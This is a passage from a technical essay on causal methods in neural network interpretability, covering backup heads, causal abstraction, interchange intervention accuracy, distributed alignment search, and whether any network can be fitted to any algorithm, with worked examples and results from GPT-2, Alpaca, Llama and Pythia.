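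He recommends treating each arrow as a claim about only the two things it connects, and keeping some components that affect other components but not the answer. He also recommends using varied data and testing components both by removing them where they are active and by activating them where they are not. He disagrees with people who say that missing a few redundant components is acceptable, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would bias the omissions.

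Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components that promote the same answer usually add up, so each component has some measurable effect. There is much stronger evidence that other components compensate after one is removed.

### Removing components together

Removing two components together can reveal effects that removing each one separately misses. The interaction between them is the effect of removing both minus the sum of their separate effects. For the two stones, either of which would break the bottle alone, the interaction is 1 - 0 - 0 = 1. If the bottle broke only when both stones hit, the interaction would be 1 - 1 - 1 = -1. In GPT-2, Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

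Testing every pair of components isn't enough, because if each of three components can do the job alone, removing any two changes nothing. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Each additional head doubles the number of possible subsets, so even the 26 heads in the circuit have about 67 million. Removing a large group can also reveal effects that removing its parts separately doesn't. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has been removed.

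Researchers have therefore looked for ways to avoid testing every combination of components. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) finds overdetermining causes by combining breaking and restoring. In a run where neither Suzy nor Billy throws, restoring either throw breaks the bottle. But this method can't find a backup that is completely off in the clean run, because copying its value of 0 in either direction does nothing. Forcing the backup on would reveal it, but may only show what an inactive pathway could do.

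Gong and colleagues first remove the known components, then measure how much each remaining component's effect grows. The number of tests rises only in proportion to the number of components. They prove that, without this removal, the usual measures can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. With their method, a randomly chosen GPT-2 backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

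Researchers still have to know which components to remove first, and the method worked less well where they hadn't already identified the backup components. Across 12 tests on several mechanisms, its rankings agreed with direct measurements of repair more often than not, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

### Which possibilities count?

Even the results of every joint intervention may not settle what caused an output. Halpern describes a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee, which an assassin had planned to poison before having a change of heart. The intended victim survives if there is an antidote or no poison, and both are true. This case has the same structure as the two stones, A or B with both at 1. Yet most people would deny that the bodyguard caused the victim to survive, while it seems odd to deny that the stones broke the bottle.

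Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock explain such differences by what is normal. The antidote matters only if we consider a situation with poison and no antidote, and they consider only situations at least as normal as what actually happened.

A similar question could arise about an attention head that lowers the logit of "John" in a sentence where nothing else raises it. The head would have mattered if another head had been promoting "John". Whether the first head caused the model to avoid "John" depends on whether we count such promotion as a normal possibility. Other heads might often promote "John" in ordinary text but never in sentences of this pattern.

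Judgements about normality also affect the test that holds other components at their ordinary values. In the network where f = -x, removing x while holding f fixed changes y, so Halpern's definition counts x as a cause of y being 0. This seems wrong, since x only triggers its own cancellation by f. The network never produces that combination of x and f without intervention, but this may not be enough reason to reject the test. GPT-2 may also never combine silent name movers with backups at their ordinary outputs, and the test seemed informative there.

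The stones and the antidote nearly support the critic of the deflationary view, because people reach different causal verdicts even when the predictions about interventions are the same. But the verdicts differ because of which situations people regard as normal. If "normal" means common in the training text, researchers can measure how common each situation is and report that alongside their predictions. Otherwise, they need to say what they mean by it, because two people could agree about every intervention on the network and still disagree about which head caused the answer.

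## When does a simple algorithm count as the causal structure of a network?

Most explanations of a network name an algorithm that its parts carry out together, such as "find the repeated name, then copy the other one". Patching one component at a time can't confirm such an explanation. The theory of causal abstraction treats the network as one causal model and the algorithm as another, much smaller one. The test is whether matching interventions on the two models have matching effects.

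### Two routes to the same result

Take a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. It has two hidden activations, h1 = 2x + 2y and h2 = z, and its output is h1/2 + h2. Someone proposes that it first adds x and y to get a subtotal S, then adds z. To test this, we need four things:

1. The low-level model is the network, with its activations as variables.
2. The high-level model is the algorithm, with the rules S = x + y and total = S + z.
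3. A map between states translates each state of the network into a state of the algorithm. Here S is half of h1, z is h2, and the total is the output.
4. A map between interventions pairs each change to the network with a change to the algorithm. Here setting h1 to 18 counts as setting S to 9.

We can intervene on the network and then translate the result into the algorithm's variables. If we run the network on (1, 2, 3) with h1 set to 18, the output is 18/2 + 3 = 12, and the result translates to S = 9, z = 3 and a total of 12. We can also translate the intervention first, by setting S to 9 in the algorithm and running it on (1, 2, 3). This again gives S = 9, z = 3 and a total of 12.

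The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if both routes agree for every intervention I that the second map covers. If τ is the map between states and ω the map between interventions, the condition is:

τ(network under I) = algorithm under ω(I)

Choosing an input also counts as an intervention, so the condition includes getting ordinary answers right.

### Exact, constructive and approximate abstraction

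Paul Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this condition in 2017 under the name "exact transformation". Two causal models with different variables are consistent descriptions of the same system when they meet it. In 2019, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined a stricter version, constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables and the groups don't overlap. Low-level variables outside these groups have no counterpart in the high-level model.

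Geiger and colleagues show in *Causal Abstraction* that every constructive abstraction combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. Treating every shade of red as "red", as in Yablo's pigeon example, merges values.

They illustrate the operations with a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, a and b. It has three hidden activations. The first two are a - b and b - a, each replaced by 0 if negative, and the third is a + b. The output is half the sum of all three. For the inputs 2 and 5, the activations are 0, 3 and 7, and the output is 5.

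The last algorithm in the example looks natural. It checks whether a is at least as large as b, then outputs a if so and b otherwise. It gives the right answer for every input, but it fails the test. On the inputs 6 and 1, the network's first two activations are 5 and 0. If we copy them into the run on 2 and 5, the algorithm's check comes out true, so the output should be a, which is 2 in this run. The network outputs (5 + 0 + 7)/2 = 6, which is neither 2 nor 5.

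The last step of the published example is therefore a mistake. An algorithm that does pass the test adds the difference between the two numbers to their sum and halves the result. After the swap, the difference is 5 and the sum is 7, which gives 6. Both algorithms compute the maximum, but only the second matches the network's intermediate steps.

Trained networks rarely fit a simple algorithm perfectly, so researchers usually rely on approximate abstraction. In 2019, Beckers, Halpern and Frederick Eberhardt proposed a version that uses the largest error over all interventions. Geiger and colleagues let the researcher choose how to measure each error, how often each intervention comes up, and how to combine the errors into one number.

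An example adapted from theirs shows why these choices matter. Suppose a system computes the last digit of a sum, and a simpler model adds the two last digits without dropping the ten. For 7 and 8, the system gives 5 and the model gives 15. If all digits are equally likely, the model is exactly right 55% of the time, off by 4.5 on average, and off by 10 at worst.

The 2025 journal version of *Causal Abstraction* also broadens what counts as an intervention. Ordinary interventions replace a variable's rule completely, which is too crude when several concepts share the same activations. The paper allows operations that edit the old rule's output. For example, an operation might change the tens digit to 5, turning 427 into 457, while the other digits still depend on the input.

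### Testing an algorithm by swapping values

In a large network, nobody knows in advance which activation values represent S = 9. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by copying the values from a run on another input. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, S is 9 on the source input, and putting that value into the base run changes the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, h1 is 18 on the source input, and copying it into the base run also gives 12.

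The network's half of this experiment is ordinary activation patching, except that the algorithm has already determined what the patched output should be.

One match is weak evidence, though. Consider a second network with h1 = x, h2 = y + z and the output h1 + h2. It adds correctly but never computes x + y. Suppose someone wrongly guesses that h2 stands for S. On the source input, h2 is 11, and copying it into the base run gives 1 + 11 = 12, exactly as predicted. This is a coincidence, which happens because x and z are both 3 higher in the source input than in the base input. Adding a third input, (2, 2, 2), exposes the mistake:

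| Base | Source | Algorithm | First network, swapping h1 | Second network, swapping h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (4, 5, 6) | (1, 2, 3) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (2, 2, 2) | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| (2, 2, 2) | (1, 2, 3) | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| (4, 5, 6) | (2, 2, 2) | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| (2, 2, 2) | (4, 5, 6) | 11 | 11 | 13 |

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. It is 100% (6 of 6) for the first network and 33% (2 of 6) for the second, even though both networks add perfectly.

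The score depends on which pairs the researchers include. If each input is also paired with itself, the second network's IIA rises to 5/9, or 56%. Those swaps change nothing, so they only test ordinary accuracy. An IIA score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers chose the pairs and what score a wrong hypothesis would get.

### Learning where a variable is

In the first network, S had its own activation. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a network in which each activation mixes two variables. The network computes "p and q" for inputs of 0 or 1, using the activations h1 = 0.94p - 0.34q and h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q. It outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8, which is correct for all four input pairs.

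Suppose h1 stands for p. On the source input (1, 1), h1 is 0.60. If we copy it into a run on (0, 1), where h2 is 0.94, the sum is 1.54 and the network outputs "false". The algorithm with p set to 1 outputs "true", so the hypothesis fails.

But the two activations are p and q rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, swap p and redo the rotation, the activations become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true". We had the right algorithm but had guessed wrong about where to find p.

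Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such rotations automatically:

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, one of its variables, a place in the network and a number of dimensions, k.
2. The method starts with a random rotation of the activation vector at that place.
3. It runs the network on a base and a source input and rotates both activation vectors.
4. It replaces k of the rotated base vector's numbers with those from the source, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network.
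5. It computes a loss, which is high when the network gives a low probability to the output that the algorithm produces after the same swap.
6. It adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the loss, then repeats the process with other pairs.

The swap changes the activation vector from h_base to h_base + QQᵀ(h_source - h_base), where the columns of Q are the k chosen directions. It adds only the part of the difference that lies along those directions.

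*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) notes that training changes only the alignment, not the network or the algorithm. The Stanford AI Lab post describes the reverse procedure, interchange intervention training, which trains the network to behave like the algorithm under swaps.

Researchers still have to choose where in the network to apply DAS. *PLOT* (2026) points out that this can mean fitting it separately at many places, and narrows the search by comparing the effects of intervening on the algorithm's variables with the effects of intervening at different places in the network. A more basic problem is that DAS searches for directions that make the hypothesis hold, so a high score on the training pairs is weak evidence for it. Researchers need to test the result on new pairs.

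Geiger, Wu and colleagues got an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on two tasks. In the first, the same-or-different puzzle, a trained network had directions that represented only whether the objects in each pair matched. The researchers couldn't break these directions down into representations of the individual objects.

The second task was judging whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The algorithm had a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But here the learned directions held the two words separately. Copying both words also copies the relation between them, so the swap works even if the network hasn't yet computed it. Perfect IIA therefore didn't show that the network had computed the variable at that point.

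### Price tags in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it to say yes if an item's price was between two limits, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and no otherwise. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

They used a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap, and tested four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly:

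| Variables to swap | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two limits as a single unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Suppose the limits are $1.30 and $8.55 and the price is $0.50. The right answer is no, because the price is below the lower limit. If Alpaca implements the first algorithm, swapping in "above the lower limit" from another run should make it say yes, because $0.50 is also below the upper limit.

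The results favour the first two algorithms. But the first scored higher than the second, even though it leaves out how the model checks the upper limit. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be because aligning two variables at once is harder than aligning one. An algorithm with a higher IIA therefore isn't necessarily a more complete explanation.

The researchers also tested whether the alignments carried over to other prompts. An alignment they learned with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 had a best IIA of 0.94 and scored 0.95 with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", only reduced the best IIA for the second algorithm from 0.86 to 0.83.

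For comparison, they ran the method on the first layer of a model with random weights, which couldn't do the task. The IIA reached at most 69%, while always guessing the most common answer would score 66%. On the tests with new prompts, the IIA fell to 0%. These comparisons make Alpaca's IIA of 90% more convincing.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for comparing mechanistic interpretability methods on the same tasks and models. Half of it scores methods for finding circuits. The other half gives researchers an algorithm and scores how well their methods locate one of its variables in the model, mostly using interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). This half includes only examples that the model answers correctly.

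Researchers design the swaps to distinguish variables that usually go together. In a multiple-choice question, for example, a model might first work out the position of the right answer and then look up its label. Suppose the base question has the labels A to D and its right answer is fourth, while the source question's right answer is second and has the label Q. Swapping in the source's position should produce B, while swapping in its label should produce Q.

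These are the scores, in percent, for the best layer of Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Variable | DAS | Selected activations | Selected sparse-autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, simple questions | 93 | 66 | 66 | 69 |
| Position of the answer, school science questions | 84 | 82 | 67 | 72 |
| Continent of a city | 77 | 69 | 73 | 61 |
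| Country of a city | 61 | 61 | 55 | 53 |
| Carried one in two-digit addition | 66 | 64 | 60 | 46 |

DAS generally did best, which is unsurprising because it is the only one of these methods that uses the algorithm to learn its directions. Sparse-autoencoder features were usually no better than individual activations.

Copying the whole vector scored 100% at its best layer for the label of the answer, but this is less impressive because doing so late in a network also copies the answer the network is about to give.

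In 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the algorithm carries a one and gets 42. If a network has a variable for the carry, replacing its value with the "no carry" value from 30 + 47 should change the answer to 32. Mueller and colleagues found only faint signs of such a variable in Llama and none in Google's Gemma 2. They suggest that the models may not have one, or may encode it in a way that rotations can't isolate.

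### A carry that the model doesn't use

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) returned to this problem in Llama 3.1. They let the method stretch and skew two of the dimensions after the rotation. This small addition was enough to make swaps change the tens digit as the algorithm predicted.

But the researchers don't think they found the carry. When they mapped the two dimensions, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one. Moving along a second direction, at right angles to the first, raised or lowered the answer by 10. Ordinary sums all lay in a region where the answer didn't shift either way. The learned map had joined the two directions, so that a difference along the first produced a change along the second.

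Removing both dimensions reduced the model's accuracy on addition only slightly, from 99.1% to 98.8%. If the model relied on them for carrying, accuracy would probably have dropped much more, because 45 of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits require a carry. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other components might have compensated. They also linked the same carry signal to changes other than 10, which suggests that their method created the link.

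They call such a result a parasite feature. In a smaller model, they found one that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, which is not a rule of English. A parasite feature resembles the patch through a silent unit, except that the direction that changes the output can also be active in ordinary runs. They conclude that a high IIA is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

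Their comparison case suggests a useful check, which is whether the swap moves a sentence to where sentences of the other kind naturally lie. It did when they aligned the real rule, in which a singular subject takes a singular verb. Ordinary singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

Researchers still apply these methods to new questions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

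### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests an explanation by replacing activations that, according to the explanation, can be replaced without changing what the network does. Connections that don't matter under the explanation get values from random inputs, and those that do matter get values from random inputs on which the relevant high-level variable is the same. If the explanation is right, the network's performance should stay about the same.

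In the first adding network, the base input (1, 2, 3) gives S = 3. Scrubbing could replace h1 with its value on (0, 3, 8), where S is also 3, and h2 with its value on (7, 7, 3), where z is also 3. The output should still be 6, and it is. An interchange intervention gives S a different value, so the output should change to a specific new value, such as 12.

For this network, the two tests largely overlap, because every combination of S and z occurs for some input. They differ when the algorithm's variables constrain one another. In the carry example, the swap combines the ones digits 7 and 5 with "no carry", which can't happen in a correct sum. Scrubbing never tests this combination, because it always keeps the carry the same as in the base input.

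In Geiger and colleagues' formal account, scrubbing uses the algorithm to choose replacement values but never intervenes on the algorithm itself, so it doesn't establish that interventions on the algorithm match interventions on the network. But scrubbing replaces values throughout the network at once, so it can reveal that a supposedly irrelevant connection matters even when swapping one variable might miss this.

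### What an algorithm adds to a list of patches

An algorithm also predicts the outcome of combinations of swaps that nobody has tried, which a list of patching results does not. For example, if we run the first adding network on (1, 2, 3) but take S from a run on (4, 5, 6) and z from a run on (2, 2, 2), the output should be 9 + 2 = 11.

The number of predictions grows quickly. If the same-or-different puzzle uses three shapes, it has 3^4 = 81 possible inputs. Swapping one of the two intermediate comparisons allows 81^2 = 6,561 choices of base and source, and swapping both from separate sources allows 81^3 = 531,441. The algorithm predicts the result of every swap, and any of those results could prove it wrong.

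Testing a sample leaves some uncertainty. If 300 randomly chosen swaps all succeed, we can be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of all 531,441 swaps would fail, but that 1% is still more than 5,000 swaps. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this problem with statistical methods designed to remain valid whenever a researcher stops testing.

Causal abstraction therefore fits the deflationary view that a causal explanation is a compact source of predictions about interventions. But the definition alone doesn't guarantee that an explanation is understandable or unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, and Wu and colleagues say that an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. A successful abstraction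 also doesn't extend to inputs or interventions outside the set it covers. The Alpaca study, for instance, only used limits between $2.50 and $7.50 apart, because the model made too many mistakes outside that range.

The definition also doesn't limit how complicated the map between the network and the algorithm can be. If researchers allow any map at all, they can make almost any network appear to implement almost any algorithm.

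## Can any network be made to fit any algorithm?

In principle, a flexible enough map can fit almost any network to any algorithm that gives the same answers. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves this for networks that meet five conditions. Distributed alignment search (DAS) rotates a layer's activations, swaps some of the resulting numbers between runs, and rotates the result back. The theorem allows any reversible map in place of the rotation.

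### What the theorem assumes

The five conditions are:

1. Someone could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of text and of digital images.
2. Every layer preserves the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations there.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one activation to spare in each layer.
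5. The network solves the task.

The theorem also requires the algorithm to solve the same task as the network. It therefore matches a network that adds numbers with every algorithm that adds them correctly, but not with an algorithm that sorts them.

The second condition rules out some matches. One network in the previous section added three numbers using h1 = x and h2 = y + z. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) both give it the activations (1, 5). If the network computed the subtotal S = x + y, setting S to 9 should produce 12 for the first input and 11 for the second. But the activations are the same, so any edit based on them must produce the same output for both inputs. No map can make this algorithm fit, because the layer has lost the value of z.

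Language models seem to lose little information in this way. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights preserves its input in every layer with probability 1, ignoring rounding. They also checked 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. A language model with a large vocabulary may be unable to produce some tokens, which would violate the third condition, but this appears to be rare.

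### How to make an adding network "multiply"

An example simplified from the proof shows how the map can carry out the algorithm's computation. Suppose a network copies three whole numbers, x, y and z, into three activations and then adds them. Someone claims that it first multiplies x by y. Their algorithm computes M = x × y, then outputs M + x + y + z - (x × y), recomputing x × y from the input for the subtraction. When the algorithm runs normally, the two products cancel, so it gives the right sum for every input.

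If we run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3) but take M from (4, 5, 6), M is 20 and the output should be 20 + 6 - 2 = 24. We can build a map that makes the network agree:

1. Give every input its own code number, such as 7 for (1, 2, 3) and 12 for (4, 5, 6).
2. Let the map turn the activations (1, 2, 3) into (7, 7, 7) and (4, 5, 6) into (12, 12, 12). The first number stands for M, since anyone who knows the input can work out M.
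3. Swap the first number, which gives (12, 7, 7). No input produces this combination, so we are free to choose which activations it converts back to.
4. The codes 12 and 7 identify both inputs, so we can work out that the algorithm's output is 24. Choose activations that add up to 24, such as (23.5, 0.5, 0).

If we do this for every pair of inputs, the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. Infinitely many sets of activations add up to 24, so each pair can have its own set, and the map stays reversible. For deeper networks, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer and uses the spare activations to carry forward information about earlier variables.

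The network still only adds, and we did the multiplication when we filled in the map. Sofia's prediction about A and B had a similar fault, because she accepted an experiment only if its result agreed with her model. Here we count an operation as "setting M to 20" because we chose it to give the output the algorithm predicts.

Checking whether the edited activations look natural might not expose the trick. We could have chosen activations very close to (4, 5, 15), which come from an ordinary input whose first two numbers multiply to 20 and whose numbers all add up to 24.

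### What trained maps can do

By the theorem, a suitable map exists, but training on a limited number of examples might not find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity and tested them on new swaps. The linear maps were rotations or reflections, and the non-linear ones were reversible neural networks, which can bend and stretch the space of activations.

The first test used the same-or-different puzzle and a network with three hidden layers. With linear maps, the algorithm that compares each pair separately fitted much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. A researcher might have concluded that the network makes the comparisons early and then combines them. With non-linear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, so the scores no longer indicated where the network makes the comparisons.

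In another task, networks had to determine whether "A and B" or "B and C" was true, where each letter stood for an equality between two inputs. One algorithm computes "A and B" and "B and C" separately. Another computes B and "A or C". With linear maps, the second algorithm fit better in later layers, where the IIA of the first approached 50%. With non-linear maps, both algorithms had nearly perfect scores. The most complex maps also reached over 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about either task.

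One exception was an algorithm for the same-or-different puzzle that stores a copy of the first object and does all the comparisons in the last step. Every kind of map scored about 50% on it, which is roughly chance. A non-linear map trained on only 1,000 swaps got over 99% of those same swaps right. When trained on 1.28 million, it never exceeded 55%, even on the training data. The researchers think the map was too small to represent the complicated function that the proof describes.

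### Random language models and new names

The researchers then turned to indirect object identification, the task about John and Mary, using the Pythia family of language models. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which represents whether the repeated name came first or second.

Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet non-linear maps achieved an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. A random model can't do the task, so it doesn't meet the theorem's fifth condition. The map can still change the model's answers when a swap combines two different inputs. Swapping an input with itself would leave the activations unchanged, so the answer would stay wrong.

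The complexity of the map was more useful as a sign of how far training had progressed. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers scored nearly 100% both before and throughout training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. The linear maps' scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

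This suggests that training made the relevant information easier to find. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see it as support for linear representations, but say they can't justify the inference formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task.

The most informative experiment used completely different names in the training and test sentences. In the main experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. Without this overlap, the researchers could no longer find a map that worked for the random model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100% and the linear map scored fairly high.

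A plausible explanation is that the map for the random model had to learn which activations went with particular names. The trained model already represented the order of the names regardless of which names they were, so a map could also work for names it hadn't been trained on.

### Dead salmon

Comparing a trained network with random ones is a useful test in general. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many places and didn't correct for the ones that would pass by chance.

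To guard against similar mistakes, the paper proposes applying an interpretability method to a trained network and to B versions of it with random weights. If k of the random versions score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is:

(1 + k) / (1 + B)

With 20 random versions, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If all 20 do as well as the trained network, the p-value is 1 and the score provides no evidence that training produced the supposed mechanism.

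The paper applied this test to probes, simple models that researchers train to read information from activations without changing them. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, did much better than guessing at predicting whether film reviews were positive, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random versions, partly because a word alone reveals a lot about its part of speech.

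These probing results are about correlations, but comparing trained models with random ones also helps with causal claims. The non-linear maps scored about as well on random Pythia models as on trained ones when the names were familiar, so a high score there meant little, but only the trained model passed with new names. A random baseline therefore has to use the same kind of map and test as the main result.

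A trained network may fit an algorithm much better than random networks do and still not run that algorithm. It could be running a different one that passes the same test.

### More than one explanation can pass

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases in a network small enough to examine exhaustively. The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", then checks whether either is true. The paper lists 56 such algorithms, found by combining simple logical operations up to a fixed depth.

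They also ran every possible circuit in the network with everything else removed. They tested both common approaches, which are to find a circuit and then interpret it, and to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Neither gave a unique answer. Different circuits could do the task, one circuit could have several interpretations, and different algorithms could pass the interchange tests.

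*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains part of the problem with an even smaller system. An input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B both copy it, and the output is the logical OR of A and B. A circuit with only A, only B, or both reproduces the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and no preference that treats them alike can break it, because they are interchangeable.

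More interventions can settle this case. Suppose X is 0 and we set B to 1. The system outputs 1, but the circuit containing only A predicts 0 because it leaves B out. The circuit containing only B fails in the same way when we set A to 1. Only the circuit with both components predicts every result.

The paper generalises this by treating an explanation as a simpler stand-in for the network that answers questions about it. Researchers choose three things:

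- which causal questions the explanation should answer, and how often each one comes up
- which kinds of explanation they will consider
- how they measure a wrong answer

The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error. If only one explanation achieves that error, ignoring harmless differences such as a rotation, the evidence identifies it. IIA fits this scheme. The questions are interchange interventions, the candidates are ways of matching an algorithm to parts of the network, and each answer is either right or wrong.

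Adding questions can't increase the number of candidate explanations that get every answer right, and allowing more candidates can't reduce it. A more flexible map allows more candidates, which is why one algorithm clearly fit the "A and B" task best with linear maps, but two fit almost perfectly with non-linear ones. This doesn't tell us which maps to allow, but it does show that when one algorithm has an IIA of 100%, others might too.

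Two algorithms can both pass, with different maps, without contradicting each other. Each one predicts the results of the swaps that its own map defines, and both sets of predictions can be right. A conflict arises when someone claims, for example, that the network "really" computes B first. People who believe that every network has one true algorithm need evidence that rules out the others.

### Comparing algorithms without naming them

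*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* instead tries to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without first specifying that algorithm. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Because this compares whole families of circuits, it matters less that one circuit can have several interpretations.

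In practice, the method makes variants of each of the two networks by changing components that don't affect the task. It then checks whether a variant's activations are more similar to its original network's than to the other network's. If they aren't, the two networks get a high score, up to 1.

The researchers tried this with 100 networks for each of six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm got high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged only 0.01. On the task about John and Mary, pairs of models from the same family (GPT-2 or Pythia) averaged at least 0.73, but pairs from different families averaged only 0.13. Earlier studies had found different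 circuits in the two families.

These results are encouraging, especially for the hand-written algorithms, where the researchers knew the right answer. But the method still depends on a choice of which maps to allow, because it measures how well a linear function can convert one network's activations into the other's. If the definition of equivalence allowed every map, the theorem would apply again and the families of circuits would no longer be distinct.

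### Does a perfect map make it true?

Philosophers raised a similar problem long before it was applied to language models. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if running a program only requires some match between physical states and the program's states, then too many things would count as running too many programs. Even a rock passes through a series of states that we could pair with a program's steps. In 1996 David Chalmers answered that the parts of the system must also have the right causal relations to one another.

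Geiger and colleagues reply to the new theorem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They point out that the theorem strengthens the old argument, because the fitted algorithm's causal predictions are also correct. They accept, in a minimal sense, that a network that meets the conditions implements every algorithm for its task if we allow every map. They add that the proof shows how to control the network, because someone who has the map can make it respond as the algorithm would.

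That is true of the adding network, but to get this control for 1,000 inputs, we would have to work out a map entry for each of the 999,000 ordered pairs of different inputs. The algorithm fits on one line only because we have put the rest in the map. A deflationist who values causal explanations as compact sources of predictions should therefore count the map as part of the explanation.

Geiger and colleagues also say that the interventions were strikingly hard to find in the experiments, even with reversible neural networks. This was true only of the algorithm that stores the first object. Non-linear maps fitted the other algorithms well, sometimes in random networks, so difficulty of training is not a reliable safeguard.

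Their main reply, as with the puzzle circuit, is that a true claim about implementation may still be a poor explanation because it may not help with new cases. A map that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to handle a new input correctly. In the multiplication example, an input we left out has no code number, so we don't know which operation would set its M.

They connect this with representation. On the account they use, an activation pattern represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern can be wrong about it. Allowing more maps therefore also allows more claims about what the network represents.

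If we choose between algorithms only by how well they fit a network, we also can't say that the network made a mistake. Suppose a network normally detects whether two objects match, but treats one mismatched pair as a match. We could propose an algorithm that compares objects correctly, or one that includes this mistake as a special rule. The second fits perfectly, but if we choose it, the network hasn't misrepresented anything. To say that it made a mistake, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits slightly worse.

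### Which restrictions have independent support?

Some ways of excluding unwanted maps just produce the answer people already wanted. If we require a map to be "natural" without first defining the word, we may call a map unnatural just because we dislike the algorithm it supports. Similarly, if we test only a short list of algorithms, one may seem to fit best only because nobody included the alternatives.

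Restricting maps to linear ones has better support. Networks repeatedly multiply and add activations, so later components can easily read information that lies along a direction. Geiger and colleagues list many tasks on which linear methods have found useful variables. They know of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly.

But this is evidence about how particular networks encode information, and other networks could encode it differently. Researchers have trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat what they read. These networks stored an item's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the vector's direction, and linear maps can't separate the two. Linearity also doesn't guarantee a good explanation. The misleading patch in GPT-2's MLP used a single direction, and DAS got a perfect score by copying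 two words, although the algorithm's variable was the relation between them.

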